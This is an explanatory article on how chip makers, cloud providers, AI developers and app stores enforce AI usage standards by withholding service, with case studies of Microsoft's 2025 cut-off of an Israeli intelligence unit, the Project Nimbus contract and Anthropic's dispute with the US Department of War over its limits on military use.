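# Withholding computing power or distribution to enforce standards for the use of AI

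## What chip makers, clouds, AI developers and app stores can withhold

A private company can enforce rules about the use of artificial intelligence by withholding computing power or distribution. Nearly everyone who runs AI at scale depends on another firm for chips, rented computers, access to a model or a place in an app store. That firm, the provider, can set a usage standard, which is a rule about what its customers may do with AI, such as a ban on mass surveillance. It can then refuse, suspend or end service to a customer who breaks the rule or will not accept it. The provider doesn't need a court or a statute to do this, and the excluded customer can be a government. Sports bodies have enforced rules in the same way for decades by excluding athletes, national federations and whole countries from competition. The practice is new in AI, and most of the cases that test it date from 2025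 and 2026.

### Four layers of supply

How much a provider can withhold, and how quickly, depends on what it sells.

The bottom layer is AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. A chip maker can refuse a customer's order, put it at the back of the queue or withhold its newest generation of chips. This mostly limits what the customer can do next year, because accelerators last for several years. Those the customer has already bought and installed keep working even if the maker objects to how they are used, although the maker has some limited control through software and support.

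Nvidia, an American company, leads the market for AI chips. Its chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). The estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, whose database *AI Chip Sales* covers five makers and uses each chip's peak speed on paper to convert it into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. Most of the database's uncertainty ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the percentages are rough, but the ranking is fairly safe.

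Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A chip maker that objected to an organisation's use of AI would often find that the organisation owned no chips and rented them from one of these five companies.

The second layer is cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power. Their programs run in the provider's data centre, so the provider can cut them off within a day at any point in the relationship. Amazon had 26% of the market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). SpaceX, which began selling cloud services only this year, already had about 3%. These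 shares cover cloud computing in general and may not match shares of AI work, since Synergy puts AI-specific services at around a third of the total.

Access to models is the third layer. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI usually keep their models on servers they own or rent, and every customer request passes through those servers. The developer can immediately refuse a request, switch off a feature or close an account. Open-weight models are the exception because the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a copy afterwards.

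Good figures for this layer are harder to find. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that, among American businesses using Ramp's corporate cards and bill payments, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in September 2026. These adoption rates overlap because many businesses pay for several models. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* puts the share of spending that goes to Grok, SpaceX's model, at 2.2%.

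The fourth layer is distribution. An app store can reject an app, block its updates or delist it, and a delisting takes effect the same day. Android has for years run on roughly seven in ten of the world's smartphones and Apple's iOS on nearly all the rest, so Google Play and Apple's App Store are the two main app stores outside China. Android owners can install software from elsewhere, while in most countries iPhone owners cannot. Delisting does the most harm to apps that are still building a user base, because copies already on people's phones normally keep working. The developer may also still offer the same service on a website.

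### Steps of severity

Between full service and none, providers have several settings. In rough order of severity:

1. The provider refuses a contract, at the outset or at renewal. The customer loses an option.
2. The provider disables one service and leaves the others running, as Microsoft did with an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025.
3. The provider suspends the whole account. Everything stops, but the customer can get it back by complying.
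4. The provider ends the relationship, and the customer has to move its data and rebuild its systems somewhere else.
5. A store removes a product. This falls on the developer and on all of the developer's would-be users, including those who broke no rule.

The order is rough because circumstances can reverse it. A refused renewal may hurt more than a suspension if the customer relies entirely on one supplier. A well-known company can survive a delisting that would put a small one out of business.

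Google's cloud terms of service (Google, 2025) are a fair example of how a provider writes these powers into a contract. Customers must follow a separate acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and restrictions in the terms themselves, including a ban on use "in a manner that breaches, or causes the breach of, Export Control Laws". When Google learns that a customer has violated the acceptable use policy, it asks the customer to correct the violation. If the customer does not do so within 24 hours, Google can cut off some or all of its services until it does.

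On a plain reading of the terms, Google does not have to give a customer that day of grace. The restrictions also forbid any use that violates the acceptable use policy, and a separate clause allows Google to suspend immediately for a breach of the restrictions. Google can also suspend at once to protect its infrastructure or other customers, or when it reasonably believes that the law requires it.

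Google can change the terms for its main cloud platform. Changes generally take effect 30 days after Google posts them, and customers who keep using the service consent to them by doing so. The published terms do not apply to customers who signed their own offline agreement. Large companies and governments are the most likely to have signed one, so the published terms are a poor guide to what a provider may do to a ministry of defence.

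### The cloud as an enforcer

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest early account of policing AI through cloud providers in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They noted that governments had begun to write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but relied largely on AI companies' reports about themselves to enforce them. Training such models takes so much computing power that few firms can supply it, and those firms already deal with every developer who rents from them. Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use these firms as intermediaries, much as they use airlines to check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks to keep records and stop illicit transfers.

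"Governing Through the Cloud" gives four roles to compute providers, its term for clouds and other owners of large data centres. As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they record how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and compare what the customer declares with what the machines are doing. As enforcers, they restrict or deny access.

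A developer who wants to train a very large model would have to notify the government. The cloud provider would ask for proof of that notification before giving access to its machines, then check whether actual use matched the declaration and report any mismatch to the regulator. If the developer broke a rule, the provider could slow the work, stop only the offending job, cut the developer's computing allotment, impose a fine or close the account.

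Heim and colleagues rated enforcement against cloud accounts as highly feasible, since providers control their own hardware and already revoke access routinely. They judged enforcement against a particular model impossible at the time, unless the provider inspected the customer's code or data. A provider can therefore shut out a customer who runs one forbidden system among fifty harmless ones, but it may be unable to block only the forbidden one.

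The paper's case study was Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order by President Biden that required reporting on very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which removed the American legal framework that Heim and colleagues hoped to build on. Their technical analysis did not depend on that framework.

### What a cloud can see

Much of that analysis concerns what a provider can learn without opening a customer's files, and the answer is a good deal. To send a bill, a cloud has to know which machines a customer rented and for how long. From this it can estimate the most computing a customer could have done:

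operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak actually used

If a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and runs them at 40% of their peak for 30 days, the chips perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the 2023 order required a report. Customers would find it hard to falsify these numbers, because the provider meters their use.

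Providers can also learn something about the kind of work a customer is running from the power draw and network traffic they monitor to keep their data centres healthy. Training a large model is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data regularly with one another but little with the outside world. A model that is answering users' requests exchanges data with the internet steadily. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on records from a research cluster, that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but they warn against relying on that figure. The researchers mostly generated the workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial cloud offers, and one error in twenty is a lot when each may mean reporting an innocent customer. A customer with something to hide can also disguise its workload, at the expense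 of some speed, or split it among several providers.

These records have a more basic limitation for enforcing usage standards. They all concern how much computing a customer does and of what type, while a ban on mass surveillance concerns the purpose of that computing. A few hundred chips transcribing speech around the clock leave much the same trace whether the recordings are doctors' dictation or intercepted phone calls. Unusual volumes of stored data or the customer's identity might arouse suspicion, but to establish a breach the provider needs more evidence, such as a declaration by the customer, a leak, a journalist's investigation or a look at the data itself.

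Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable as a routine method. They look instead to "confidential computing", hardware that would let a customer prove one fact about a workload without revealing anything else. Google's cloud terms, however, give Google the right to investigate any potential violation of its acceptable use policy, and the investigation may include the customer's data. For its generative AI services, Google also runs automated tools to detect abuse, and may log a customer's prompts when the tools find signs of it. A company that supplies the model is better placed to judge what a customer is using it for than one that supplies only the machines.

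### Three kinds of standard

When a provider suspends an account, it matters a great deal whose rule it is enforcing, even though the suspension looks the same from outside whatever the reason.

The standard may be the provider's own. The company then writes the rule, interprets it, decides whether a customer has broken it, and can change the wording next month. Some of these rules have little to do with ethics. Google's terms, for example, forbid cryptocurrency mining without written approval.

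The standard may be one that an industry or profession shares, as sports federations share an anti-doping code. No single firm can rewrite a shared standard to suit itself, and an excluded customer cannot switch to a competitor with laxer rules. AI has very few shared standards so far. Heim and colleagues suggest industry-led standards, but mainly for protecting customers' privacy.

The rule may instead be a government's order, in which case the provider acts as the state's agent and has limited freedom to refuse. Export controls and sanctions work this way, and they may soon cover more cloud computing. The US House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict Chinese companies' use of controlled American chips through data centres abroad. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that analysts at the bank JPMorgan think enforcing the act could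 require American authorities to make Asian clouds verify their customers and obtain licences.

Government and private rules mix easily. Google's clause on export controls makes a government's rule a term of its contracts, which Google can enforce without waiting for an official to ask.

### Dependence, leverage, legitimacy and capture

Whether a threat to withhold service changes a customer's behaviour depends on how much the customer would lose by moving to the best alternative. This loss is the customer's dependence on the provider. A customer that can move to an equally good rival over a weekend is hardly dependent, however much it spends. Leverage is the power over the customer's behaviour that dependence gives the provider.

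A company's market share is only a loose guide to its leverage. SpaceX has about 3% of the cloud market, yet it is Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power, according to Ramp. It may therefore have considerable leverage over one leading AI developer, though it has almost none over most of the world.

Customers also become less dependent on a provider as they prepare to replace it with a rival or with their own systems. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia accounts for only 28% of the capacity in the future computing deals that leading AI developers have announced, according to Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026). The estimate covers planned capacity rather than present sales, but it shows buyers spreading their risk. Switching has become easier too. One developer told JPMorgan that getting models to run on chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival, now took three days, down from six to twelve months a year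 earlier, NDTV Profit reports.

China is the largest example of buyers turning to other suppliers under pressure. After the United States restricted sales, Nvidia's shipments there fell 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. Shipments by the Chinese company Huawei rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives Nvidia 34% of the Chinese market and Huawei 28%. American policy was not the only cause, since Beijing was also promoting domestic chips and making companies seek approval to import Nvidia's.

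Providers also depend on their customers. In Ramp's data, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and businesses that have signed or seen large contracts with the two developers report that the customer has more bargaining power. A provider loses almost no revenue by cutting off a student or a small start-up, but it must be willing to lose substantial revenue to enforce its standards against one of its biggest customers.

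A provider can have a great deal of leverage, meaning that exclusion works, without legitimacy, meaning that those bound by it have good reason to accept the provider's right to impose it. A decision can be lawful under the contract and still lack legitimacy, for instance because the provider made up the rule after the event or heard only one side. For enforcement on a regulator's behalf, Heim and colleagues wanted formal rules on when developers may lose access, a clear division of authority between government and industry, and a process for appeal and correction. Nobody obliges a company to offer any of these when it enforces its own terms.

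Capture occurs when the provider, a government, a large customer or a pressure group uses the standard, or the power to enforce it, to serve an interest other than its stated purpose. A company could use a safety rule to shut out a competitor, and several of the biggest clouds sell AI models of their own. Capture can also take the form of leniency. Heim and colleagues point out that where a cloud and an AI developer are the same firm, or close financial partners, both gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Leniency is harder to catch than exclusion because there is no excluded customer to complain.

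## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli intelligence unit, and a contract that forbids cut-offs

For much of 2025, employees, investors and human rights groups accused Microsoft of leniency towards a valuable customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, which rents computing power on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off one military unit's access to some Azure services after finding evidence suggesting that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms forbid. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), this was perhaps the first time a major American technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army since the war in Gaza began. The case is unusually well documented because reporters obtained internal documents, Microsoft published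 the outcome of two reviews, and the Israeli press reported what the ministry did next.

### A separate area of the cloud

The unit was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military and is roughly equivalent to the American National Security Agency. It could already store the phone calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, wanted to store the calls of millions of Palestinians, so that officers could listen to past calls of people who later came to their attention. Military servers could not hold that many recordings.

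In November 2021 Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters and won support for a customised, segregated area within Azure. By early 2022 Microsoft engineers, some of them veterans of the unit, were in daily contact with it. The project's slogan inside the unit was "a million calls an hour". This account comes from *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, +972 Magazine's version of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and drew on internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian.

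Microsoft disputes how much its leaders knew. It told the reporters that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, that the relationship concerned cybersecurity, and that the company had never known about the surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary heard enough to guess about it, since the unit told them that it had run out of server space and that the files were audio. According to the leaked documents, the unit also told Microsoft that it meant to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. The evidence is fairly strong that Microsoft knew an intelligence agency was bringing it huge amounts of sensitive data, but weaker that anyone at headquarters knew the data included ordinary people's phone calls.

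Microsoft had a good commercial reason not to ask, because in 2023 it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

Some Israeli officials worried about the arrangement from the start, because much of the data would be stored abroad. In a 2022 legal opinion, the Justice Ministry warned that foreign supply-chain laws could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. It cited laws in France and Germany that required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and a similar law that the Netherlands was preparing. The unit went ahead anyway. One source told +972 that buying servers would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft, so the unit's dependence on Azure may have been partly Sariel's choice.

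### The review that found nothing

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to AP's reporting in Fortune, the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results against its own AI targeting systems. By March 2024 its monthly use of Azure's AI tools was 64 times the September 2023 level, according to leaked documents cited in *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which the digital rights group Access Now wrote with Amnesty International and others in 2026.

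In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a first review, for which it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm for more fact-finding. It reported "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms. It also said that it cannot see how customers use software on their own servers, or into the cloud services that the ministry buys from other companies.

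The recordings that the Guardian later described were on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands, so neither blind spot explains why the review missed them. IHRB suggests that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the people who knew the most were the least forthcoming, and that senior executives later had to consider that staff in Israel might have concealed information. Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies* raises a more basic objection by asking how Microsoft could know that a government customer was complying if it does not look at the customer's data.

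It is also somewhat unclear which rule the reviewers had in mind. In its May statement, Microsoft said its terms forbid use that inflicts harm or that affects individuals in ways the law prohibits. On 15 August, after the Guardian's report, it updated the statement to add that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance. Microsoft says it has applied that principle around the world for more than two decades. Still, a customer could fairly complain that the company stated the rule most clearly in public only when it was about to enforce it.

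The protests continued after the May statement. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference that month. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to examine how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. The request could embarrass management, but the investors' combined $80 million of shares was too small a fraction of the company to outvote it.

### The Guardian's figures

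On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and its partners published their investigation. The leaked documents suggested that by July the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters calculated that this was equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio.

Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and +972 says the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The conversion into 200 million hours of audio works out at about 58 megabytes per hour, which is closer to the quality of a music file than a phone call. More heavily compressed recordings would take up much less space. The figure is best read as an illustration of how much audio would fit in that amount of storage.

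The reporters based their account of how the recordings were used on what sources told them rather than on documents. Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the recordings. Several sources insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

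The Israeli military first replied that it worked with companies under "regulated and legally supervised agreements". After publication, it said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. Microsoft's findings in September seem to contradict that second statement.

### An investigation without opening the files

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. Protests continued in the meantime, and some protesters broke into the office of the company's president, Brad Smith.

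In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees on 25 September that two principles had guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open a customer's content in this type of investigation. The investigators therefore read only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages.

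Billing records show which services a ministry's subscriptions use and in which country, and staff emails can show what the customer told Microsoft's salespeople and engineers about its plans. The investigators used such sources to establish that the ministry was using AI services and was storing data on Azure in the Netherlands. Both findings were consistent with the Guardian's account.

They could not tell from these records what was in the storage. The Guardian had sources in Israeli intelligence who said what the files were. Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not reach because of its privacy commitments to customers, so he claimed only that the company had "found evidence that supports elements of The Guardian's reporting". Microsoft has never published a list of those elements.

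Investigators who cannot see content also cannot reliably clear anyone. Without an outside source, if they read only invoices and emails, they will find a breach only if somebody wrote it down. This probably explains much of the difference between Microsoft's answers in May and September, because in the second review the investigators had a precise allegation to check, with a named country and a type of file.

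Microsoft could have inspected the defence ministry's files, as Google's published terms allow Google to do with its customers' files. But that would have alarmed Microsoft's other government customers, and Smith told employees that customers' trust in their privacy has business value.

The ministry had some chance to respond. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, issued at the end of the process, the company told the ministry of its decision, discussed it with officials and let them offer information showing that their use of "the disabled services" had been consistent with the terms. The wording suggests that officials got this chance when the services were suspended or afterwards. Microsoft has not disclosed the ministry's reply. The ministry also had no one outside the company to appeal to, a weakness that bears on whether such enforcement is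 fair.

### What Microsoft cut, and what it kept supplying

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Smith referred only to "a unit" within the ministry, which the press identified as Unit 8200. The unit lost large-scale data processing and AI tools for analysis, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025). The newspaper says Azure had offered the military more than storage, including models for recognising patterns, identifying targets and analysing communications in bulk.

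Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, supplying software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI, including language translation, and helping to protect Israel from cyberattacks. The translation service is awkward for Microsoft because AP had reported that the military used Azure to translate intercepted calls and messages. Microsoft may have kept the service only for units that use it innocently, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

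AP asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military controls. Microsoft declined to answer, according to AP's report in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Cutting off a subscription enforces a usage standard only if the provider can recognise the same work under another account, and invoices alone would not usually be enough for that.

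Microsoft's supply of ordinary software to Israel was never in doubt. Shehadi (2026), in the Middle East Eye article *Revealed*, found that Microsoft had signed a contract worth more than $100 million with the Israeli government in 2024. *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*, an account of that finding in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, gives the value as 464 million shekels, or about $125 million, for software licences until 2027. Israel's finance ministry had disclosed the contract in an annual report but had not named the products or the units using them.

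### Where the data went

The Israeli military had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of them, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, and the military hastily moved them out after the Guardian's August report. The move came up to seven weeks before the cut-off, so Microsoft took away the unit's tools and storage space but seems not to have erased any data or stopped the military from taking it.

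Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the military replied to questions about it. In its final summary, Microsoft repeats only press reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing platform. Access Now and its co-signatories instead write that Microsoft allegedly helped move the data from Europe to Israel before disabling the services.

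These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because Amazon has agreed to run data centres in Israel. There is reasonably good evidence that the data left the Netherlands. Amazon is the most likely destination, but nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed this on the record.

In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported estimates that defence computing units had recently shifted a substantial share of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, and now relied on Microsoft mainly for simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft comes up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

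### European law reaches the Israeli office

On 3 December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint against Microsoft with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises the company because its European headquarters are there. The complaint concerned data protection, not the European supply-chain laws that the Israeli Justice Ministry had feared. The council alleged that Microsoft Ireland's processing had facilitated the killing of civilians in Gaza and still enabled mass surveillance, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* (2025). It acted for a group of people whose data was at issue, including residents of Gaza.

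The complaint also treated the removal of the data as a possible offence in itself, citing allegations by Microsoft employees that the company had helped to remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). The council also sent the regulator internal Microsoft files. Microsoft disputed the council's claims about the effectiveness of its inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). The regulator said only that the complaint was "currently under assessment", according to AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, so an adverse ruling could cost Microsoft far more than it hoped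 to earn from Unit 8200.

Shareholders also pressed Microsoft at its annual meeting in the same month. The ministry's contracts came up, and one proposal would have required a report on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. Globes describes the European servers as the company's "Achilles heel" in this campaign.

The consequences for staff came in May 2026, when Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel for four years, was leaving. Several managers from the office's governance department left as well. Microsoft temporarily put the Israeli office, which had reported to Dubai, under Microsoft France. Globes reported that a team from global management had flown to Israel some weeks before the announcement to examine the sales department that dealt with the ministry, and had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local management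 had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Globes, the team also looked at military units besides Unit 8200 and found further patterns of use that the company considers breaches of its terms.

Microsoft has confirmed only that Haimovich left. Globes relies on unnamed industry sources for the reasons, and its report does not include the accounts of the people who left.

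### The final summary

Microsoft published its summary on 4 June 2026, a date given by Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company announced five follow-up steps:

1. It will strengthen the review that it carries out before signing contracts related to national security.
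2. It will look again at how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. It will periodically review its acceptable use and national security policies, and how they apply when a project grows or a war breaks out.
4. It will give employees more guidance on what the policies mean in practice and when to escalate a concern.
5. It will give employees more ways to raise concerns, including a channel called "Trusted Technology Review" that accepts anonymous reports.

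The second step addresses the least familiar problem, which is that an engineer with an Israeli clearance may learn what a project is for and be legally barred from telling anyone at headquarters. The company then has to enforce its policy knowing less than its local staff. According to *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), an article on the technology site The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the inquiry had considered whether employees in Israel felt divided loyalties. The Decoder also points out that Microsoft left the departures in Israel out of its summary.

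The steps should help Microsoft refuse a bad contract and hear from worried employees earlier. But they don't let Microsoft verify how storage that a government has already rented is being used, so it will still depend on someone inside to tell it.

### Who moved Microsoft, and who was dissatisfied

IHRB concludes that outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than criticism from its own staff, triggered Microsoft's actions. The timing supports this. Employees had protested publicly for many months without getting any service cut off, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after the Guardian published specific allegations. But an account of the case should still include the employees. Smith announced the decision in a message to them and acknowledged how many cared about it, and Microsoft employees were among the sources for the later European complaint. It is harder to say how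 much the legal risk in Europe influenced management, since only outsiders have described it as a motive.

Human rights groups welcomed the cut-off and asked for much more. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) calls it "an important first step" and urges Microsoft to review all its business with Israeli authorities. Amnesty International (2025) asked the company to investigate every contract and sale of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Hossam Nasr, a dismissed Microsoft employee and an organiser of the employee campaign No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision unprecedented but said it covered "a small subset of services to only one unit".

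The 2026 joint letter criticized Microsoft for not saying which services it had suspended and which remained active, and asked for the full findings by 15 May. The summary three weeks later did not meet that request, because Microsoft released neither Covington's report nor a list of the services. Privacy International, which discloses that it receives free legal work from Covington, argues that cloud companies should either monitor how governments use their systems or stop selling to militaries and intelligence agencies. Monitoring would settle the problem of evidence, but a provider that watches a government's data closely enough to catch abuse would itself gain considerable surveillance power.

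An Israeli security official told AP anonymously that the cut-off would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, though an official in that position would probably say so whether or not it was true. Israel Hayom wrote that moving to another cloud would take time and that Azure's real-time analysis was an advantage. Both could be right if the unit had already copied its data and only had to rebuild the tools around it. There is no public evidence that Unit 8200 stopped collecting the calls.

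### Project Nimbus

Israeli defence units have been moving to Amazon and Google, which hold a very different contract. In 2021 Israel awarded them Project Nimbus, a programme to move the data of government agencies, security services and military units to the cloud. The deal was worth $1.2 billion, according to Arab News' *Google, Amazon agree to Israel’s ‘wink’ demand to signal foreign data access* (2025). Microsoft did not win the tender, so much of its work for the ministry ran on European servers under its standard terms.

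The Nimbus contract is not public, and its clauses are known from two sets of leaks. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on Israeli finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire's republication of that investigation, *No restrictions and a secret wink*, describes two unusual demands: Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, and they must secretly notify Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data.

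The second demand concerns gag orders. A court that orders a cloud company to hand over data can also forbid it to tell the customer. Under the reported arrangement, the company would instead send the Israeli government a payment whose amount would indicate which country had asked. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* calls this a "winking mechanism". If it works as reported, a company could obey the wording of a gag order while defeating its purpose, and a court might well treat the payment as a breach. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

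The news site The Intercept had published the other leaks earlier, from inside Google. Privacy International's summary of that reporting independently supports the first demand. According to one internal Google document, the company was "not permitted to restrict" which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency, chose to move to Google's cloud. The contract let the government "make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. A Google lawyer had warned in 2020 that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages.

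Google has said publicly that its terms of service bind Israel like other customers, and that Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The first claim is difficult to reconcile with the internal documents, which refer to "adjusted" terms of service. The second could accurately describe Google's intentions without limiting what the customer may do. The reporting on the ban on restrictions is fairly solid because two separate sets of documents support it, while the evidence for the signalling arrangement comes only from the Israeli documents.

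### How a contract removes the power to withhold

Microsoft could act against Unit 8200 because its standard terms applied to the ministry and gave the company grounds to switch services off. Under the Nimbus contract, as reported, Google promised not to use this power. Suppose Google found Unit 8200 storing millions of intercepted calls on Google's servers, in plain violation of the company's acceptable use policy. Google could complain to the ministry, but if it suspended the account, it would breach the contract and the customer could seek a remedy.

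The arrangement also makes a violation harder to discover. Microsoft's investigators could at least read the correspondence of their colleagues in Israel. According to The Intercept's documents, Google created a team for Nimbus of Israeli nationals with security clearances, whose job included receiving information they could not share with the rest of Google. Google's headquarters might therefore never learn of a breach that the team knew about.

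Nimbus also gives Israel some protection from the outside pressure that Microsoft faced. Because the data is in Israel, European regulators have less power over it. If a foreign court ordered a company to disclose data in secret, the signalling payment would warn the Israeli government, which could then object through diplomatic channels or move the files.

Globes reports that Microsoft has not agreed to such extensive use of its technology by security forces in Israel or elsewhere. Microsoft thereby kept its power to enforce its standards, and the ministry responded by moving work to Google and Amazon, which had given that power up. A large buyer with several suppliers to choose from can make it a condition of the sale that the supplier won't cut it off. Google and Amazon will have few opportunities to regain that power, because the first term of Nimbus runs for seven years and The Intercept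 reported that extensions could bring the total to 23.

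## Anthropic's two limits on military use and the Department of War's response

Israel secured its protection against a cut-off before it bought anything from Google or Amazon. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, wanted similar protection from a supplier whose product it was already using. It told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to accept an "all lawful uses" term, which lets a government customer use an AI model for anything the law permits, regardless of the supplier's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human deciding on the attack. The department then excluded Anthropic. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the exclusion.

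### What the department had bought

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the relationship between Anthropic and the Department of War. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which it obtained through Anthropic's partner companies. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into its work.

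Anthropic's acceptable use policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had included the two prohibitions from the start, and the department had never called them a security risk.

Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing the two limits. In its commercial service, it trains Claude to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and binds customers to a usage policy. Claude Gov has a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's subscriptions, but Anthropic had to rely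 on the department's promise and would probably have needed a leak to learn of a breach. In practice, Anthropic could withhold only its agreement to the next contract or its next model.

### The talks

That next contract came up in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department demanded the "all lawful uses" term in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which cites a later Anthropic court filing for the date. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

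Amodei defended the two limits partly on technical grounds. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If he was right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled out the surveillance that worried Anthropic. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

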